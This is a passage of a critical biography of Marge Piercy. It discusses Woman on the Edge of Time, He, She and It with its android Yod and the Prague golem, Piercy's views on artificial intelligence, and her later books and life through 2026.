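After doctors put electrodes in her head, Connie tries to reach Mattapoisett but arrives somewhere else, where the air is yellow and everyone takes drugs all the time. She meets Gildina, a woman surgically altered for sex who lives in confinement on short-term contracts with men. "Now we all belong to a corporate body," Gildina explains; hers is called Chase-World-TT. The rich live for centuries on platforms in space. Gildina considers the poor hardly people, "just walking organ banks." *Breaking the Promise of Perfection* (Poll, 2024) cites a critic who expects Gildina to end up in the organ bank for having talked to Connie.

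Both futures have advanced biology. Mattapoisett uses it to share motherhood among more people. In Gildina's world, as Gloria Steinem notes in Early Bird Books' *Woman on the Edge of Time Still on the Edge*, women are either breeders or sexual companions, and men use surgery on the body and brain to become stronger and angrier servants of their companies. This is the future the experiment on Connie leads to if it succeeds. William Gibson has reportedly called the short chapter a source of cyberpunk, but Kirkus Reviews (1976) thought its cartoonishness the book's "one really glaring flaw." It is certainly cruder than the hospital chapters, and less frightening. Piercy had spent years studying what corporations did, but she exaggerated it here, whereas she drew the hospital from life.

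The villagers are at war with what remains of the rich, and their own existence is uncertain. "We are only one possible future," Luciente tells Connie, adding that people of Connie's time who fought for change often believed a revolution was inevitable. Piercy had heard this many times in SDS. If the good future were certain, Connie could simply wait for it. The villagers contact her because ordinary people in the 1970s, including those who seem powerless, will help decide which future comes about.

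### Contact or hallucination

Piercy never settles whether Connie really travels to Mattapoisett. After one visit, Connie herself wonders whether pain has "broken the hallucination." The staff keep her heavily drugged, and the village offers what the ward denies her, including good food, affection and people who listen. A reader named Daniel Abraham pointed out to Walton that one of the doctors Connie wants to kill is called Redding, and that "redding" is also the villagers' word for learning. Connie could be imagining the future from details of the hospital.

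Some details suggest that Connie's visits to the future are real. They start before anyone operates on her brain. She takes Luciente for a young man and later discovers that she is a woman, which would be an odd mistake to make about her own hallucination. She also meets ideas there that she does not hold. For example, she accepts her doctors' distinction between a drug's effects and its "side effects" until Luciente tells her that they are all effects. This isn't proof, since dreams also surprise the people who have them. The case file doesn't settle the question either. Its account of Connie's education differs from hers, but the hospital may have understated it or she may have exaggerated it.

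For most of the novel, whether Luciente is real matters less than it might seem. Even if she is, Mattapoisett is only a possible future, and one that Connie imagined could give her the same reasons to resist. The question matters a great deal when Connie kills. If the contact is real, she has joined a war that the villagers are also fighting. If she imagined it, she is a prisoner killing people who had put electrodes in her head, which some readers will still call self-defense.

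Walton first found the ending depressing, later read it as a small victory, and then began to doubt that reading. Connie recognizes the poison as a weapon of the powerful, like the electrodes and the Thorazine, whereas the villagers' ancestors made their world by organizing. As she comes closer to killing, she finds it harder to reach Mattapoisett. She was not really violent before the treatment, which may have made her so. She also acts from hate, while the villagers sing that an army of lovers cannot fail.

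Poll thinks the novel justifies violence in defense of a better world, and Luciente supports this view: "Power is violence. When did it get destroyed peacefully?" But Luciente's approval of fighting doesn't show that these particular deaths helped. Elizabeth Fifer takes a position in between in her review, also titled *Woman on the Edge of Time* (Fifer, 1977). In her reading, Mattapoisett's values have no outlet in the present except destruction, so Connie is a destroyer who may start the change but can't complete it. This reading fits the text best, because Connie can no longer reach the village, she loses her hope of release, and Piercy gives no sign that she has saved anything.

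### Feminist utopias of the 1970s

Piercy connects the several utopias women wrote in these years with the gains the women's movement was then making. When women have to defend such gains, she thinks, they have less energy for imagining a complete alternative. She also agrees with the novelist Joanna Russ that utopias are "reactive," meaning that writers include whatever they find missing around them. "Utopia is work that issues from pain," Piercy writes, and she compares it to the recipes that starving women in concentration camps recalled for one another.

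Russ's own novel *The Female Man* (1975) includes Whileaway, a future world without men. When an interviewer asked why she had left them out, Russ replied, "The Whileawayans wouldn't let me." Fifer thinks Piercy borrowed from Russ, particularly the idea of women trained for many jobs, and then took on the harder task of keeping men in. Piercy therefore had to show, as Russ did not, how men might become fit to live with as equals, and in Mattapoisett she does this by making them mothers.

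Ursula K. Le Guin's *The Dispossessed* (1974), about anarchists who have settled on a barren moon, differs from Piercy's novel most in its use of technology. Danny Reviews' *Woman on the Edge of Time* places Le Guin's book in the classical anarchist tradition and finds Piercy much more inventive about what modern technology could do, especially in biology. Le Guin's anarchists abolish property and government, but their women still give birth. Piercy thought inequality between the sexes would survive those reforms unless people also changed how they had children.

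### Reviews and reputation

The entry *Piercy, Marge 1936–* reports a "cool reception by critics." The least favorable review may have been Roger Sale's in the *New York Times Book Review*, which provoked a letter from Gloria Kaufman, an English professor at Indiana University. Kaufman's *Letter to the Editor of the New York Times Book Review* (1976) reports that Sale wrote that Piercy had "nothing to add" about mental hospitals and that her futures were neither frightening nor inventive enough to match those of Doris Lessing or Le Guin. Kaufman answered that by this logic Conrad should not have written about the sea, because Homer already had. She disagreed that the book was uninventive but accepted that Sale was entitled to that opinion. She objected that he had ignored the moral dilemma at the book's center.

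Other reviewers were warmer, and the reception is more fairly described as mixed than cool. Kirkus Reviews called the novel "blatantly flawed, yet persuasive and involving" and the most fully imagined utopia since *The Dispossessed*, but made the familiar charge of polemic, complaining that its villains all wore black hats. Henley, writing in the radical magazine *Science for the People*, wanted to go and live in Mattapoisett. Penguin Random House still prints praise from *Newsweek* and *Publishers Weekly*, though it chose the most favorable phrases.

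The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction finds the hospital chapters deeply moving but the two futures hard to believe. It describes Mattapoisett as "primarily a utopia of personal relationships" rather than of social and technological structures, best taken as a dream. One cause, which Fifer had already noticed, is that Connie comes as a guest, so she sees a feast, a funeral and a coming-of-age ritual, but seldom an ordinary day. The village does have institutions, as the argument over the forest shows, but Piercy only sketches how the villages run an economy and a war together.

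Still, for Piercy personal relationships were a political structure. "The Grand Coolie Damn" describes a macher who ruled his staff through love affairs that nobody would mention in public. No constitution would have stopped him, but a worming might have, because everyone there would have discussed the affairs.

The novel's reputation has grown. David Pringle put it at number 81 in his guide to the hundred best science fiction novels published in English between 1949 and 1984, a list with only seven books by women. According to the Science Fiction Awards Database, it also made the retrospective short list of the James Tiptree Jr. Memorial Award, which honors science fiction and fantasy that explores the roles of women and men.

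In 1981 Piercy called the novel "the best I've done so far." Much later, in Mary Mackey's *Interview with Marge Piercy*, she declined to pick a favorite but said she was much prouder of her less conventional novels than of those mainly about relationships. She named *Woman on the Edge of Time* first and *He, She and It* second.

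## "He, She and It" and the work since, 1991–2026

Piercy had wanted to write a golem story ever since her grandmother Hannah told her the legend. In a 2017 interview for the Jewish Women's Archive, she told Emily Cataneo that she worked out how to do it only when she connected the golem with artificial intelligence. *He, She and It* (1991) has two artificial men, one made of clay in Prague around 1600 and the other built in a laboratory in the mid-twenty-first century. Each exists to defend a Jewish community but begins to ask questions unrelated to defense.

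### Where the novel came from

Hannah's funeral had turned Piercy against Orthodox Judaism when she was fifteen. By the mid-1980s she was active in Jewish religious life again, in movements where women had an equal part. From 1986 to 1991 she advised P'nai Or, a group in the Jewish renewal movement, on a new prayer book, and in 1993 she joined the international board of Aleph, the movement's main alliance. *Piercy, Marge 1936–* lists eight years as poetry editor of the Jewish magazine *Tikkun*. She belongs to the Reconstructionist branch of Judaism, which holds that each generation may remake the religion. She told Cataneo that the branch's concern for the environment made it natural to put Jews and a ruined climate in the same book.

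She also wrote poems for this life. On the Jewish Women's Archive site, she mentions poems for the Sabbath, for the new month (which she thinks of as particularly a women's holiday) and for seven items on the Passover seder plate.

One part of *He, She and It* had been in Piercy's head since the 1960s. Around 1965 she was a visiting fellow at the Institute for Policy Studies, a left-wing research center in Washington, where a colleague, Arthur Waskow, showed people some fifty pages of a novel he was attempting. It began with a nuclear attack that destroyed Jerusalem. The Soviet Union and the United States then collapsed, and New England had an independent Jewish commonwealth. Waskow never finished the novel. He reviewed *He, She and It* with delight in *Tikkun* without recognizing anything from his draft, and was puzzled that Piercy thanked him in the acknowledgements. In a note he added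 to the review, Waskow recounts that she explained the connection when she came to dinner years later.

For *He, She and It*, Piercy read the scientific papers she could find on global warming, did just as much work on artificial intelligence and consulted the AI laboratory at MIT. People there became fans of the published novel and compiled a glossary of its Yiddish for non-Jewish readers. She also went to Prague twice, read nearly everybody else's golem stories and studied the Maharal, the historical Rabbi Judah Loew, whom legend credits with making the golem. For the novel's corporations, she extended what she had learned in her NACLA days. She seems to have paid for all this research herself. In *Living Off the Grid*, an interview with Terry Bisson, she says she applied several times for Guggenheim fellowships, once for this novel, but has received very few grants in her life.

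Molly Templeton, in an essay for Reactor, points out that the acknowledgements also name Donna Haraway. Haraway's "Cyborg Manifesto" uses the cyborg, part human and part machine, to represent people who don't fit the usual divisions, including the one between men and women. Piercy's manufactured man is strictly an android, since no part of him was ever human. Templeton thinks Piercy chose the word "cyborg" deliberately, and the debt to Haraway makes that likely.

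The novel also belongs to cyberpunk, the science fiction of computer networks, altered bodies and corporate rule that William Gibson made famous with *Neuromancer* (1984). Piercy may have influenced the genre before she borrowed from it. The evidence that Gibson thinks so is Piercy's own author's note in the magazine *Subnivean* (2025), which quotes him calling her 1976 novel the "birthplace" of cyberpunk but gives no source. "Birthplace" also seems generous, because Gildina's chapter has the corporations and the surgery but little resembling the computer networks through which Gibson's characters move.

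### Tikva and Prague

In the future half of *He, She and It*, the United States has collapsed, the sea has covered much of the coast, and a war has left the Middle East a blank on the map. A handful of corporations, the "multis," have replaced governments in what people now call Norika. Their employees live in domed enclaves and are close to indentured. Nine-tenths of the population live outside in the "Glop," a poisoned sprawl where gangs and warlords rule. Piercy's website describes a few "free towns" that belong to nobody. One of them, Tikva ("hope"), is a Jewish town on the hills that remain of Boston.

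This is roughly Gildina's world again, but Piercy had learned to make it frightening on a smaller scale. Shira Shipman works for a multi called Y-S, which regulates its employees' behavior. As the novel opens, she has lost custody of her young son to her former husband. Connie Ramos also lost a child to a system she could not challenge, but Shira is an educated professional. Shira goes home to Tikva and to Malkah, the grandmother who raised her.

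In Tikva, a scientist named Avram Stein has secretly and illegally built Yod, a machine that can pass as a man. Yod is named after the tenth letter of the Hebrew alphabet because he is Avram's tenth attempt. Some of the earlier ones were too stupid to use. Others were violent because they became conscious all at once, with everything they would ever know already in their heads. Malkah, who helped to program Yod, built in a delay so that his awareness would arrive by stages, but he still remembers it as terrifying.

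Avram gave Yod strength, logic and the drive to protect, while Malkah gave him a need for connection and the ability to change himself. A reader could object that this repeats an old stereotype in which the man supplies reason and force and the woman supplies feeling. Templeton answers that Piercy is describing what their society taught Avram and Malkah to value, and that Yod, who gets both sets of lessons, is free to choose among them. This is convincing about Yod but less convincing about Avram and Malkah, who divide the work between them much as the stereotype would predict.

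Avram hires Shira to teach Yod to behave like a person. At first she finds it absurd that everyone calls Yod "him." They practice ordinary encounters, and he becomes less literal and better at understanding people and their metaphors. Shira has believed since adolescence that she could never love anyone else as she had loved Avram's son, Gadi. That belief turns out to have been a kind of programming too, and she eventually falls in love with Yod.

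Meanwhile Malkah leaves Yod a bedtime story in the Base, the town's computer network, about Joseph, the golem whom the Maharal makes to guard the Prague ghetto. Joseph is huge, clumsy and immensely strong. As he goes about his duties, he wonders about everything he sees, including why people laugh, why men keep playing cards when they lose more than they win, and what it means to mourn. He saves the Jews of Prague, but the Maharal destroys him when he becomes uncontrollable.

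Malkah tells the story partly to give Yod an ancestor, which Waskow connects with the Passover command to tell one's child what happened. The story also warns of what a maker may do to a creature who has served his purpose. The reader knows from early on what happened to Joseph, the last guardian of this kind, and so has that warning in mind for the rest of the novel. Yod might end differently because he can alter what he is, which Joseph could not do.

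Malkah brought up her granddaughter Shira to believe that, by a family tradition going back ten generations, each woman gave her child to her own mother to raise. Early in the novel, Malkah admits that she made this up to explain why Shira's mother had not wanted to be a parent. "It was a good story, wasn't it?" she says, while Shira feels all the rooms of her childhood change places. Piercy had grown up with storytellers like Malkah, and here she considers what it is like to have built one's life on such a story.

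### Yod's refusal

The people of Tikva have to decide what Yod is. Waskow asks whether Yod can vote in the town meeting and whether he can be one of the ten Jews needed for public prayer. Yod works, feels and believes himself to be a person, but Avram built him to fight and expects him to obey.

Yod saves Tikva and helps Shira rescue her son, but he objects to having been made both a weapon and a conscious being, because he can hate what he has to do and still have to do it. At the end he destroys himself and the laboratory that produced him, so that nobody can build others like him and use them as weapons against their will.

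The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction describes the ending as the android sacrificing itself "so a Jewish commune may live." This is true but leaves out Yod's destruction of the laboratory. Avram designed Yod to die for the town if necessary, but destroying the laboratory is Yod's own idea, and it ends Avram's project.

Shira, grieving, then discovers that enough data survives to make a new Yod, or something close to him. She seriously considers it before deciding that free will matters more and that all the information must be destroyed. The replacement would have existed to love her, which is a gentler purpose than killing, but he would have had no more say in it than Yod had in being a soldier. Like the women of Mattapoisett, Shira gives up a power of creation so that nobody will hold power over someone else.

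This is the best thing in the novel, though Piercy leaves a difficulty in it. Yod was a success. Malkah had learned how to create an artificial mind without driving it mad, and had made it able to become something its makers did not intend, so someone could make another Yod and not give him a war to fight. Shira's decision rules out a peaceful Yod as well as a weapon. Her caution is reasonable in her world, since a multi would pay a great deal for the design and use it without the machine's consent. But the multis have their own laboratories and can still try to build such a machine after the loss of Avram's.

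### Reviews and the Clarke Award

Two of the less satisfied reviewers had nearly opposite complaints. Malcolm Bosse, in the *New York Times Book Review*, granted that Piercy was confronting large issues but found her future unbelievable and thought the book read "more like an extended essay on freedom of conscience" than like a fully equipped novel. Diana O'Hehir, in *Belles Lettres*, was "amazed at the fertility of Piercy's imaginings" and did not fault the story's energy, but she missed an examination of the questions about creativity, science and destruction that Piercy had seemed to raise at the start.

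O'Hehir is closer to right. Piercy settles whether to make another Yod through what Yod and Shira do, as a novelist would, and leaves the strongest argument for making one mostly unspoken. An essay on freedom of conscience would have had to address that argument. Bosse is more convincing about the opening. Even Anne-Marie Conway, who liked the way Piercy combined Yod's story with the golem's, thought in the *Times Literary Supplement* that the early chapters were heavy with detail and that Piercy only later relaxed and began to enjoy herself.

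Admirers tended to like the mixture itself. Marleen Barr, a scholar of feminist science fiction, called the novel "a ground-breaking example of Jewish feminist fabulation" and "a triumph." She also enjoyed it as a woman's fantasy, with a perfect lover and father and houses that need no housework. Piercy's website reprints Barr's comments along with those of Danny Yee, who considered the book a far greater novel than *Neuromancer*, with deeper characters and a more sophisticated grasp of where its ideas would lead. Yee added that *Woman on the Edge of Time* perhaps had more bite.

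The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction is less enthusiastic, describing the parallel between android and golem as "essentially metaphorical" and typical of mainstream writers who occasionally write science fiction. That seems unfair to the Prague chapters, because Yod takes Joseph's story as a fact about his own kind and it affects what he does, which makes the parallel part of the plot.

The British edition, *Body of Glass*, won the Arthur C. Clarke Award in 1993 for the best science fiction novel published in the United Kingdom the year before. Science Fiction Awards Database's *Arthur C. Clarke Award 1993* (2012) lists Kim Stanley Robinson's *Red Mars* as the runner-up and Connie Willis's *Doomsday Book* further down. Two of the seven judges represented the International Science Policy Foundation, so the panel that chose Piercy's novel over Robinson's detailed account of settling Mars included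 more than fans and critics. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction also credits the American edition with a James Tiptree Jr. Award, but this appears to be a mistake, since the awards database's page on Piercy records only a place on the short list.

### Piercy on artificial intelligence

In November 2017, Cataneo asked Piercy whether she thought AI was promising or dangerous. Piercy said it was potentially both. She answered as a power structure researcher would, saying that AI, like all science, depends on "who gets to control it, who funds it, what it's used for." She also suspected that AI would have a growing place in "our endless wars."

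She then went further than most people would have in 2017. She expected machines to come close to independent thought, and to become conscious, "faster than we imagine," and she said people would have to consider what rights and duties followed. She asked whether it would be murder to shoot down a machine with advanced AI. She also asked whether such a machine would be a slave and, if so, whether people should free it.

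She left these as questions. Her prediction about war required only knowing who pays for research. Her prediction about consciousness is much less secure, because reasoning and feeling may not arrive together. A machine could become very good at reasoning without feeling anything, and then nobody would be enslaving it. The problem doesn't come up in the novel because the reader has Yod's own memory of how frightening it was to wake. Outside fiction, someone would have to establish whether a machine feels anything before answering her questions about murder and slavery.

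*He, She and It* also gives an answer that she didn't offer Cataneo, which is not to build such a machine. Once Yod exists, every choice about him is bad. Using him is slavery, switching him off may be murder, and freeing him would leave the town without its defender.

Piercy has generally been more interested in how well the book predicted the future. In 2017 she told PEN America that she would send it to a leader who imprisons writers, as a preview of where society seemed to be heading. She told Cataneo that just about all her predictions were unfortunately coming true. In a 2020 interview with Mary Mackey, she said that she had been "a little optimistic" about the climate, and that the ethical issues about artificial intelligence "have only grown," along with people's reliance on the internet and their devices. That may be her latest public remark on the subject. The posts listed on her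 blog from July to November 2026 have titles about her garden, her health and the heat.

### Later books and public positions

Piercy published six more novels after *He, She and It*. She is proudest of the historical novels *City of Darkness, City of Light* (1996), about the French Revolution, and *Sex Wars* (2005), about the United States after the Civil War, for which her research ran to 1,900 pages. The contemporary novels revived the argument about her politics. In *The Longings of Women* (1994), a homeless woman of sixty-one cleans houses by day and sleeps in churches or at the airport. Constance Casey, in the *Washington Post*, called the writing "artless and humorless" but praised Piercy's "militant sympathy" and her eye for concrete detail.

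*Sex Wars* was her last novel. She told Bisson that New York publishers would no longer take her fiction because she was too old, too left-wing and too feminist, and because they judged each new book by the sales of the one before. The second reason would also apply to many writers who don't share her opinions. She and her husband, the writer Ira Wood, had run a small company, Leapfrog Press, partly to publish other novelists in this position. They gave it up after ten years, when they could no longer afford it.

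Piercy published her memoir, *Sleeping with Cats*, in 2002. She describes it as a book about her emotional life, but Publishers Weekly thought this an understatement because the book also reveals a lot about her writing and politics.

She told Bisson that she was still a "socialist-anarchist-feminist." In 2017 she told Cataneo that elections were "more than ever, a spectator sport," but on the night of the 2026 midterms she stayed up until almost midnight, when her side took the Senate. A few days later, in *Hello, Sun!* (2026), she wrote about new possibilities for democracy.

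In 2013 Piercy signed "Forbidden Discourse," a statement by radical feminists that defended women-only conferences closed to transgender women. A reply that Ruth Pearce republished cited the statement as part of an increase in "transphobic feminist activity." Piercy has since taken the other side. In a 2024 blog post she asked why people shouldn't decide that they had been assigned the wrong gender, and in *Hello, Sun!* she wrote of transgender people that "we live with them and know and trust them."

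Knopf published her twentieth collection of poems, *On the Way Out, Turn Off the Light*, in September 2020, when she was eighty-four. She called the poems in its section on growing old "honest and difficult and sometimes funny." In October 2022, her heart stopped. She corrects people who tell her that she almost died. "I died and the rescue squad was able to revive me," she writes in *Death and Euphemisms* (2026), an excerpt from the book that resulted from the experience.

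She began that book, *The Hour of My Death*, soon after leaving cardiac intensive care, and revised it six times. It is a journal of the following year that mixes diary entries, poems, gardening advice and recipes. Its model is the Japanese form zuihitsu, in which a writer follows whatever comes to mind. NetGalley's *The Hour of My Death* (2026) lists the publication date as October 27, 2026, and Piercy's home page names Sibylline Press as the publisher. She started a new collection of poems as soon as the book went into production. She explains in *The Great Excavation* (2026) that, having died once, she could die again at any time, and she wanted both books out first.

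Piercy wrote in *Poetry Collection Submitted*, her blog post of October 20, 2026, that her agent was reading her collection *Love Among the Tombstones* and her editor at Knopf was expecting it. She thought it was strong, but marketing had got in the way of her previous submission, "so who knows?"
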